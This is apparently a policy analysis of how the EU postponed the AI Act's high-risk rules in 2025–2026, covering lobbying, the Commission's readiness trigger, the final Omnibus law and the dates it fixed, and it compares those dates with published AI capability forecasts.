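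Touzet advises concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. The old threshold makes that harder, because each additional model above 10^25 operations adds another set of risk assessments for the same 72 people to read.

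## Who asked to stop the clock in 2025, and what did the Commission propose?

In the first half of 2025, companies and several governments asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, its high-risk rules, or both. The rules for general-purpose models still began on schedule in August. The proposed delay was called "stopping the clock", a phrase from sustainability law. In April 2025 the EU had postponed companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for abuses, while it was still negotiating what those duties should be. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025), the Polish government wanted to use the same method for the AI Act. Legislators could then agree on new dates quickly and debate the content later.

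### The campaign for a delay

In May 2025, reports emerged that the Commission might postpone parts of the Act (DLA Piper, 2025, *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act entry into application*). Poland, which then held the Council presidency, put the idea to EU ministers on 6 June. It proposed delaying the dates of the AI Act and other digital laws where technical standards were not yet available (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table*).

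Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, made no commitment at the meeting, but said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act" (Report's *EU could postpone flagship AI rules, tech chief says* (2025)). Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, then told MLex that member states wanted "enforcement under some conditions", not a freeze on enforcement. The Commission's eventual proposal was closer to this than to a simple pause.

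Later that month Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to start "without there being common standards" (Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*). Stieffatre's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation* reports that the idea was also gaining support in the Czech Republic and Germany.

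CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, was more worried about the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply within weeks although the code of practice had not yet been published. A group of European founders and investors made the same complaint on 1 July, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

The best-known request came two days later, in an open letter from European business leaders organised by the EU AI Champions Initiative. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz. The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* counted 46 executives when the letter came out, and the initiative's website now lists 58 names. None of the large American AI developers signed, although General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the initiative. Most of the signatories run companies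 that mainly use AI. A few, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, develop models, so a delay would postpone duties of their own.

The executives asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the main duties that had not yet started, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. This would have moved the model rules to August 2027 and the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to August 2028, eight months later than the date the EU has since adopted. They wanted to give companies time to prepare and legislators time for "further simplification of the new rules", so they would have had a reason to ask for a delay even if every standard had been ready.

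The executives expected AI to matter as much as steam power and the internet, but they gave no year or milestone. They argued that its importance was a reason to delay the rules, because they feared European industry would fall behind in adopting it. The same expectation could also be a reason to apply the rules sooner.

Pressure also came from the United States. Vice President JD Vance criticised the EU's "excessive" regulation in February. In June the US Chamber of Commerce backed a delay. Zach Helzer, writing for the Chamber, complained that the authorities, guidance and code of practice were not ready, and that the problem "isn't just timing, it's substance". It is hard to tell how much difference American pressure made, since several European governments and many European companies were also asking for a delay.

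### From refusal to proposal

The Commission responded to the campaign on 4 July, the day after the executives' letter. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists, according to the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He explained that the Parliament and the Council had written the deadlines into law and the Commission had to enforce them.

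This was correct, but the Commission is also the institution that proposes changes to EU law. Regnier mentioned a simplification package planned for later in the year. A journalist then pointed out that Virkkunen had told Politico that week that the Commission would decide in August whether to delay the dates, depending on the standards. Regnier did not contradict her. The Commission had refused only to ignore the dates in the existing law, and could still propose a new law to change them.

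The model rules took effect on 2 August, so the executives did not get that half of their request. The code of practice had been published by then. On 16 September, Draghi (2025) said in *Mario Draghi in Brussels* that the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified companies' responsibilities. Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, had written an influential report on Europe's competitiveness the year before. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks".

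Draghi also wanted enforcement to judge models by "their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". No other prominent call for delay came as close to linking the law to what AI can do. But he meant assessing models after the fact, and did not suggest using their capabilities to decide when the high-risk rules should start.

Others thought a pause would not be enough. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's 2021 draft, wanted to stop the Act and undo the parts that already applied, or else change it substantially. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes him and describes an American entrepreneur whose tutoring program adapts to each pupil. The entrepreneur said he would stay out of Europe because his product would soon be illegal there. He overstated the problem, since the Act allows high-risk tutoring software that meets its conditions and bans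 only the part that infers pupils' emotions. But if those conditions are too expensive for him, starting them sixteen months later will not help much.

Commission officials continued to deny that they were planning a general pause. On 22 September one of them, Yvo Volman, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium" (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)). That wording did not rule out a partial delay. Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency from Poland, still wanted one. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said of companies that had no standards to follow, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" (Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*).

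Poland also suggested postponing only the penalties for high-risk systems, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. The duties would have started on time and the fines later, much as they did for general-purpose models. This would have kept the legal protection while reducing the risk for companies trying to comply without standards.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Since July, the standards bodies had missed a deadline at the end of August, and many member states had missed theirs for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission had also finished consultations in which companies complained about both delays. In October the EU's heads of government had asked it for an ambitious package to simplify digital rules.

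### How late were the standards?

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the law, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver harmonised standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to 31 August, which they also missed, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis that accompanied the proposal.

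At the July briefing, a journalist said that the standards were not expected until the summer of 2026. Regnier gave no date and said only that they would be ready when they were ready. If the journalist was right, the standards would be about a year late and would arrive just before, or even after, the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Virkkunen had told Politico that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were finished, so by her measure that start date was already unrealistic.

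Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company can comply without them. It then has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means, and an authority may later disagree. In some cases, following the standards also lets a company assess its own product instead of paying an outside body.

The Commission's staff estimated that waiting for standards or similar tools would save companies between €68 million and €204 million a year. They took the 2021 estimate of the high-risk rules' cost, €200 million to €600 million a year including verification, and assumed that costs would be 34% higher without standards.

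The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages reported for this question fit only 15 or 30 answers. A fifth of those who answered expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 40% gave no figure, and the rest gave lower ranges. The average is 34% if the highest group is counted as 80%, each lower range as its midpoint, and everyone who gave no figure as zero. Without the zeros, it would be about 57%.

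The estimate could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because companies that want a delay have a reason to report high costs. The few answers are good evidence that companies considered standards important, but weak evidence of how much money the delay would save.

### The case against delay

Consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations told the Commission that work on the rules should not slow down, because a slowdown might lead companies to stop investing in compliance. Some standards bodies agreed, even though late standards were the main argument for a delay. Trade unions and many citizens also warned against weakening the Act's protections. In September the Parliament had asked for simpler compliance without compromising the aims of EU policy.

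A delay can also be unfair to companies that prepared on time, because they have already paid for documentation and testing, while competitors that waited can postpone those costs. But the companies in the Commission's survey had volunteered to start early, and just over half of those that answered a question about their difficulties cited the late standards. Preparing early did not necessarily make a company oppose a delay, perhaps because it had learned how hard it was to prepare without standards.

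The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the Commission's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and objects that the proposals came without a comprehensive assessment of their likely effects.

The European Commission decided that it did not need an impact assessment. In its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it described the changes as technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept for the dates, because it could have compared a fixed delay with Poland's idea of postponing the penalties, or with keeping the original date and quickly publishing guidelines to use until the standards were ready.

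Commission staff acknowledged that people would have to wait longer for the Act's protection of their fundamental rights. They considered this proportionate because the alternative was rules that companies might find extremely costly or practically impossible to follow. But they estimated only the savings for companies, not how many job applicants or borrowers a flawed system might treat unfairly during the extra months.

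### The readiness trigger

The proposal's official number is COM(2025) 836. Instead of simply choosing a later date, the Commission proposed a readiness trigger, under which the start of the high-risk duties would depend on when the tools for complying with them were available. It would have worked as follows:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.
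2. Six months later, the duties would start for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education.
3. Twelve months after the decision, they would start for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.
4. If the Commission made no decision, or made it too late, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the tools were ready, a company selling software to sort CVs would have had to comply from 1 September 2027, and a maker of AI for robot-assisted surgery from 1 March 2028. Both dates are earlier than the final deadlines, so the decision would have shortened the delay. The table compares this with a later decision and with no decision.

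| Invented date of the Commission's decision | Annex III duties start | Annex I duties start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission had decided on 1 July 2027, the six-month period would have ended in January 2028, after the final deadline for Annex III, so that deadline would have applied instead. Only a decision before 2 June 2027 would have affected the Annex III date.

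The trigger could be met without finished harmonised standards, because the Commission could also count its own guidelines or "common specifications", technical rules it can adopt itself when standards are missing. The proposal set no test for when such tools were "adequate" and no deadline for the Commission's decision. This would have let the Commission start the rules even if the standards bodies were still late, but it would also have given the Commission a lot of control over a date that legislators normally set.

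Companies would have had less certainty too. They would have known the latest possible date from the start, but might have had only six months' notice of the actual date for Annex III, half the time Virkkunen had mentioned in July. The decision would also have determined how long companies had to get existing products onto the market before the rules applied, and so qualify for the exemption for older systems.

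Waiting for standards can also reward companies for working slowly, since they send experts to help write the standards they will have to follow. The final deadlines limited this problem. Legislators eventually dropped the trigger and kept the two final deadlines as fixed dates.

The Commission did not propose changing the start date of the general-purpose model rules. For generative systems already on the market in August 2026, it proposed giving providers until 2 February 2027 to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output. Legislators later moved that deadline two months earlier.

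### Did the Commission use a capability forecast?

The proposal's reasons for moving the high-risk dates are that standards, guidance and national authorities are late, and that these delays would create costs. The Commission's explanation of the proposal, the legal text and the part of the staff document on the AI Act contain no forecast of what AI will be able to do by any date. Yet in May 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had said that she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026.

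Commission staff used public data and growth rates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, to help estimate how many systems the AI Office would have to supervise under its new powers. They estimated at least 230 systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more inside large online platforms. They warned that the real number could be much higher because AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human help, were developing quickly.

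The Commission used this uncertainty to argue for more staff. It did not consider whether the spread of agents should affect the high-risk dates, although companies could use the same agents to screen job applicants or assess borrowers while those rules were on hold.

The trigger would have made the dates depend only on how quickly standards bodies and regulators finished their work. If a new model had made it much easier to automate hiring, the Commission could not have started the duties early for that reason. It would still have had to confirm that the compliance tools were ready and then wait six months. Rapid progress might even have delayed the rules, if the people writing the standards had needed more time to cover new kinds of systems.

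## How did the postponement become law, and on what grounds?

The Commission proposed the readiness trigger in November 2025. Arba Kokalari of Sweden and Michael McNamara of Ireland led the work on the proposal in the Parliament. Their draft report of 5 February 2026, *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening* in its Dutch version (Kokalari and McNamara, 2026), replaced the trigger with fixed dates. Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, sent governments a text on 18 February that did the same.

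Both texts fixed the application dates at the latest the Commission's proposal allowed, 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

### Why fixed dates replaced the trigger

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects 21 governments' comments on the Cypriot text. Germany agreed that companies needed the standards, but thought the trigger risked "adding complexity and prolonging uncertainty". It argued that only fixed dates would give companies legal certainty and let them prepare properly. Ireland and Estonia argued the same, and Denmark, Sweden and Hungary supported the new dates.

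Legal certainty means that people can know in advance what the law requires of them and when those requirements begin, but the trigger would have left the start date open.

If the trigger stayed, Germany also wanted national governments to have a say in whether the compliance tools were adequate, and it wanted clear criteria for judging them. Fixed dates avoided that dispute because they require no such decision.

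Business groups disagreed about how to set the dates, according to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted the two fixed dates that legislators chose. FESI, the sporting goods industry's federation, welcomed "the removal of conditionality", as the European Outdoor Group reports. But SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted to keep the link to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year between the publication of standards and the start of the duties.

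The small businesses' argument was reasonable, because without standards a large company can pay lawyers to work out what the Act requires, while a small one has less guidance.

Dropping the trigger could only lengthen the delay, because the hiring rules now start in December 2027 no matter how early the standards are ready. Legislators gave up the chance of an earlier start in exchange for a date that companies could plan around.

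Some governments wanted a shorter delay or none. Germany preferred a twelve-month delay for both groups, which would have started the hiring rules on 2 August 2027, four months earlier than under the law. Austria wanted the duties to start on time and only the fines to come later, as Poland had suggested in 2025. Until the fines began, authorities could have advised companies and asked them to correct problems.

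### The failed trilogue of 28 April

The Council adopted its position on 13 March. Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot deputy minister for European affairs, said the position would bring "greater legal certainty" (EACCNY, *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*). Two parliamentary committees voted for the same dates five days later. Kokalari said she wanted "predictable, stop-the-clock, simplified rules" (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*).

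The full Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators held their first trilogue the same day.

They therefore had nothing to negotiate on the high-risk dates. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note dated 17 April, lists five political issues for the second trilogue, and the high-risk dates are not among them. The postponement still depended on the outcome of the negotiations because it was in the same law as the unresolved issues. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) had warned about this in February. The association wanted legislators to ask for a separate proposal containing only the delay,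 pass it quickly, and then take their time over the rest.

The second trilogue, on 28 April, broke down after twelve hours over AI in regulated products, as Casovan explains in *AI Act Omnibus*. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, companies must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products under Section B laws, such as aircraft, those requirements apply only after the EU has written them into the product laws. The Parliament wanted to move every law from Section A to Section B.

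This would have spared manufacturers two sets of rules. But the Council note warned that the change would largely exempt these products from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future", because the EU would first have to amend each product law. For a maker of surgical AI, the change could have mattered more than the new date. McNamara himself, who was negotiating for the Parliament, warned that it could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying".

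It could also have delayed the standards further. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the work on AI standards at CEN and CENELEC, hoped that legislators would not change the structure of the high-risk rules. He wrote that changing it would invalidate some of the foundations his group had been working on for years.

Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May, which is why some Council documents date it to 6 May. The Parliament got the machinery law moved out of Section A, which had contained twelve laws. For the other eleven, the Commission can switch off particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as high-risk unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

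### Six days before the deadline

The Parliament voted on the Omnibus four times in 2026. *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (Agence Europe, 2026) reports the result of June's committee vote, and *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* (Agence Europe) reports the result of the last vote.

| Vote in the Parliament | For | Against | Abstained |
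|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, 18 March | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| Full Parliament, 26 March | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| Committees on the deal, 2 June | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| Full Parliament on the deal, 16 June | 423 | 57 | 174 |

The number of opponents hardly changed between March and June. The deal passed easily in the final vote, although more than a quarter of the members who took part abstained. The Council of the EU approved it on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July.

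The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July. If it had entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, as the original Act did, it would have taken effect on 13 August, and the Annex III rules would have applied for eleven days before being postponed. Legislators avoided this by having the Omnibus enter into force on the third day after publication, 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

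Companies therefore had little legal certainty in the months before the change. After the talks failed in April, Casovan said it was complicated whether they should stop counting on an extension and prepare for August, because the institutions agreed on the new dates but the August date was still the law. A company that stopped preparing in March was right to expect a postponement, but it was relying on a political promise.

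The change also makes the new dates a little less credible. Legislators moved a fixed date days before it arrived, and companies may reasonably wonder whether they would do it again if the standards are still not ready in autumn 2027.

### The grounds given in the law

The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain the postponement mainly in two recitals of the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In Recital 2 they write that late standards and member states' late arrangements for supervision and product assessment have made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also mention consultations in which companies and others asked for more clarity.

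In Recital 40, which deals with the dates themselves, the legislators repeat that standards and national authorities are late, and add that common specifications and guidance are late too. They conclude that these delays "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the high-risk duties, and that keeping the old date would risk a significant and unjustified increase in costs.

They put no figure on those costs. The European Commission had estimated that the whole proposal would save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Even on the Commission's highest estimate, less than half of that came from the new high-risk dates. The largest saving, €222.75 million, came from relaxing companies' duty to train staff to understand AI.

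These grounds support a delay, but they don't explain its length. Recital 40 contains no calculation of when the standards will be finished or how long companies will then need. The legislators explain the gap between the two new dates as consistent with the gap between the original ones, but the original gap was twelve months and the new one is eight.

The legislators also did little to make sure that the standards would arrive on time. They set no deadline for them, and wrote in Recital 40 that the Commission "should ensure" that the tools are in place "in due time", but recitals are not binding. The law does set deadlines for some of the guidance, such as 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety laws and 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring systems after sale. If the Commission publishes the monitoring guidance on the last permitted day, companies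 with products in Annex III will have only three months to use it.

Denmark noticed a related problem. By postponing whole sections of the Act, the Cypriot text had also postponed the Commission's duty to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Those guidelines were already late, and Denmark wanted them at least six months before the rules applied. Legislators excluded the duty to publish them from the postponement but did not guarantee the six-month gap.

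None of the 47 recitals contains a forecast of AI capability. The closest provision elsewhere in the law is a new list of codes showing which kinds of AI each body that assesses high-risk systems is competent to judge. One code covers "emerging AI technologies" and names agentic AI, so the legislators knew about agents, but they used the category to classify assessors rather than to choose a date.

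The pace of AI did come up in the negotiations, in a dispute over giving existing generative systems extra time to add machine-readable marks. Poland, which had led the call for a pause in 2025, called the extra time a red line. It argued that because generative AI was developing so rapidly, regulators should "adapt as swiftly as possible to emerging risks rather than postpone safeguards". Belgium, Greece, Spain and Austria also opposed the extra time. Legislators settled on a deadline of 2 December 2026, a month later than the Parliament wanted.

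Poland was describing progress that had already happened, so this was not a forecast either. Its argument would apply equally to the high-risk rules, because AI that screens job applicants is also developing rapidly. But in the comments on the Cypriot text, no government gave that as a reason to keep the old date for such AI.

### Were national authorities ready?

As of March 2026, only eight of the 27 countries were on the Commission's list of national contact points, though some of the others had probably chosen authorities without completing the formalities. The Commission does not appear to have published a total for mid-2026, and it is unclear how much the situation had improved by the time the Omnibus became law.

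Governments were therefore postponing the high-risk rules partly because of their own delays. Germany also asked for more time to set up national supervision, or else for a period in which the Commission would not take late countries to court. Ireland wanted the other governments to consider this. Legislators adopted neither request, and any country that has still not named its authorities is in breach of the 2025 deadline.

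The Council and the Parliament gave governments another year for one task, which is to set up at least one regulatory sandbox in each country. In a sandbox, companies can test AI under an authority's supervision before selling it. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. The Council wanted to move it to 2 December 2027, the day the Annex III rules start, but the Parliament objected that companies needed the sandboxes well before then. They agreed on 2 August 2027, four months before those rules start.

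The law also addresses a shortage of assessors. Under certain conditions, bodies that already check medical devices, toys and other products can assess the AI in them without first getting a new approval. They must apply for that approval by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products begin to apply.

### The ban on nudification systems

The Commission's proposal did not include the nudification ban. Spain suggested it to the other governments early in 2026. Agence Europe links the ban to the scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress others in photos.

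Several governments were wary of adding the ban. Finland warned that any new prohibition could slow the negotiations and push the Omnibus "ever closer to the start of August 2026". Belgium supported the ban but did not want it to delay the rest of the Omnibus, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws. The Council nevertheless included the ban in the position it adopted on 13 March, and the Parliament included it on 26 March. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

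In Recital 10 the legislators justify the ban by citing "technological and societal developments" since they passed the original Act, including the widespread use of such systems. In Recital 11 they call the need for a prohibition urgent. They were responding to something people were already using AI to do. The ban restricts the sale and use of image generators, so it will also cover far more capable future ones, but it does not stop companies from developing them.

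The EU can evidently act quickly when it sees a harmful use of AI, but conditions in this case were unusually good. Legislators were already negotiating a suitable law and had to finish it by the summer. The harm was easy to understand, the victims were identifiable, and hardly anyone wanted to defend the practice in public. A ban also needs less preparation than the high-risk rules, since companies can comply by blocking certain images and do not need new technical standards. If the scandal had come a year later, legislators would probably have needed a new proposal from the Commission, and the ban would have taken longer.

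The ban also came too late for people whose images were already circulating, since it applies only from December 2026. To act earlier, legislators would have had to rely on a prediction of the harm.

### Systems sold before the new dates

The postponement has a lasting effect because Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their design changes significantly. According to Recital 39, a system qualifies if the company sold or put into service at least one unit of the same type and model before then.

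Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. A supermarket chain buys the first copy on 15 November 2027, and 300 more employers buy the same program during 2028. The high-risk rules for hiring start on 2 December 2027, but none of these copies has to meet them, because the first was sold 17 days earlier. Under the original date, the company would have had to comply from its first sale.

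A competitor that launches a very similar program on 10 December 2027 must meet all the high-risk requirements before selling it. Applicants for the same kind of job could therefore have different legal protection depending on whether the older or newer program rejected them.

If the first company replaced the AI model in its program in 2029 with a more capable one that also interviews applicants, this would probably be a significant change, and the company would then have to meet all the requirements. Correcting a spelling mistake in the menu would not count as a significant change. Routine updates are harder to judge, especially if they affect how the program ranks people.

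Spain wanted all exempt older systems to comply by 2 August 2030, the deadline for those intended for public authorities. It thought the exemption left older systems "devoid of effective regulatory oversight". Spain said its proposal was not a red line, and the other legislators did not adopt it. The Article 5 bans and the EU's data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply to older systems.

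The exemption may be less useful for software than for machines. A company can sell the same lift for ten years, but a hiring program built on another company's model may have to change when that model is withdrawn. Fast progress in AI would also give companies a commercial reason to make upgrades that end the exemption. But a company that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid large improvements, including ones that would make its program fairer.

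## What did capability forecasts say when each date was set?

EU legislators did not cite a capability forecast as a reason for any date, but public forecasts existed each time they chose or moved one. In April 2021, the main survey of AI researchers put AI that could do every human task about forty years away. By the summer of 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over all coding by 2028, while others did not expect AI to outperform most professionals until about 2050.

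### April 2021

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results. Researchers estimated when two milestones would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted the technology. The main one, "high-level machine intelligence", is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor", is reached when the same is true of every occupation.

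| Survey | Published | 10% chance of machine intelligence | 50% chance of machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation | Answers on machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2018 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 | 259 |
| 2022 | August 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 | 461 |
| 2023 | January 2024 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 | 1,714 |

Only the 2016 survey results were public when the Commission published its draft. The 10% year, 2025, is more relevant to the law than the 50% year, because the Commission seems to have expected its rules to apply by about April 2025. Taken at face value, the survey gave roughly a one in ten chance that AI would outperform people at everything by about then. That is a high probability for such a large change, but the survey was fairly small and five years old when the draft was published.

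Other forecasts from around that time also pointed to the middle of the century. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that in January 2022, nine months after the draft, the median forecast for the first general AI system was 2055 on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, not published until 2022, found a median of 2060 for AI that could do almost all human tasks.

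### December 2023

When negotiators reached their deal on 9 December 2023, the latest published survey in the series was from 2022. The researchers surveyed had given AI a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2029, two years after the last original date in the Act. By that estimate, all of the rules would very probably apply before AI reached that level.

Researchers had already shortened their forecasts, though. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Grace and colleagues sent their survey to more than 18,000 researchers and got 2,778 responses. The 50% year was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, after moving only one year closer between 2016 and 2022.

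These results came out in January 2024, after the negotiators had reached their deal but in time for members of the Parliament to read them before voting in March. The new 10% year was 2027, the same year as the last of the original application dates. That would have been a weak reason to ask whether the high-risk rules for products could start sooner, since most of the probability was still decades away.

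The researchers expected some smaller milestones much sooner. They gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could, without human help, build a website from scratch that takes payments, and download and improve a language model. Under the original dates, all the high-risk rules would have applied before 2028. The high-risk rules for products now start in August 2028.

### November 2025

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known short-timeline forecast. In its detailed scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of the year.

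The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for all this, but their medians, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, for example, had a median of 2030 for AI that codes better than the best human programmers. A median can be later than the most likely year when a forecaster thinks that AI will probably arrive soon but might take decades.

According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic all moved their forecasts later during 2025. On 30 December their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the group now thought that AI would speed up research less before that point.

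When the Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, the people best known for predicting that advanced AI would arrive soon were becoming less worried about 2027. Someone following their forecasts could have thought a sixteen-month delay was less risky than it had seemed in April.

Between January 2022 and June 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system moved 22 years earlier, to 2033. By then, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also predicted that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, would arrive within five years.

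Nine days before the Commission's proposal, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts expected much slower progress than the company leaders did.

The 23% figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* comes from experts' predictions of how their own panel would later judge the pace of AI progress. The institute at first presented it as the experts' probability of rapid progress by 2030, then revised that description.

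### May to July 2026

The short-timeline forecasts moved earlier again before legislators agreed on the new dates. On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

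Five weeks later, negotiators agreed on the new dates, the last of which is 2 August 2028. Kokotajlo had thus given an even chance that AI would take over all coding at a leading company before the last high-risk rules applied, or shortly after.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for a broader milestone, AGI. The institute surveyed them between 20 April and 11 May and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human workers.

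The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the experts therefore gave it about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and their estimate did not reach 50% until around 2057. Most short-timeline forecasters would put the even-odds year decades earlier.

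*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, April 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, found intermediate forecasts. Prediction markets and models based on growth in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s.

The latest forecast from the AI Futures Project has much shorter timelines than any of these. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

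Their main new evidence came from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. It had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect from AI by November.

Legislators could not have used this forecast in July. Setting a date years ahead from this group's median would also be hard, because the median moved later by years in 2025 and then earlier by more than a year in 2026.

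### Why do the forecasts differ?

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different milestones. Kokotajlo's Automated Coder only has to replace software engineers at one company. The institute's AGI has to cover every mainly non-physical occupation, be on sale at a reasonable price and convince most of a panel. If a company built such a system for its own use in 2028 and began selling it in 2030, forecasts of 2028 and 2030 could both be right.

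Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it and when it starts to transform society. AI researchers usually forecast the first of these, while economists usually forecast the last. In US manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI could spread much faster, because companies can sell it online to people who already have computers.

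Forecasts can depend as much on the wording of a question as on the milestone. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the year with a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations was about seventy years later than the year with a 50% chance of machines that could do all tasks. The two years should be close together, since occupations mostly consist of tasks. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or counted the time needed to adopt AI despite instructions not to.

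The surveyors also asked half the researchers how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half how likely it was to be reached by certain years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

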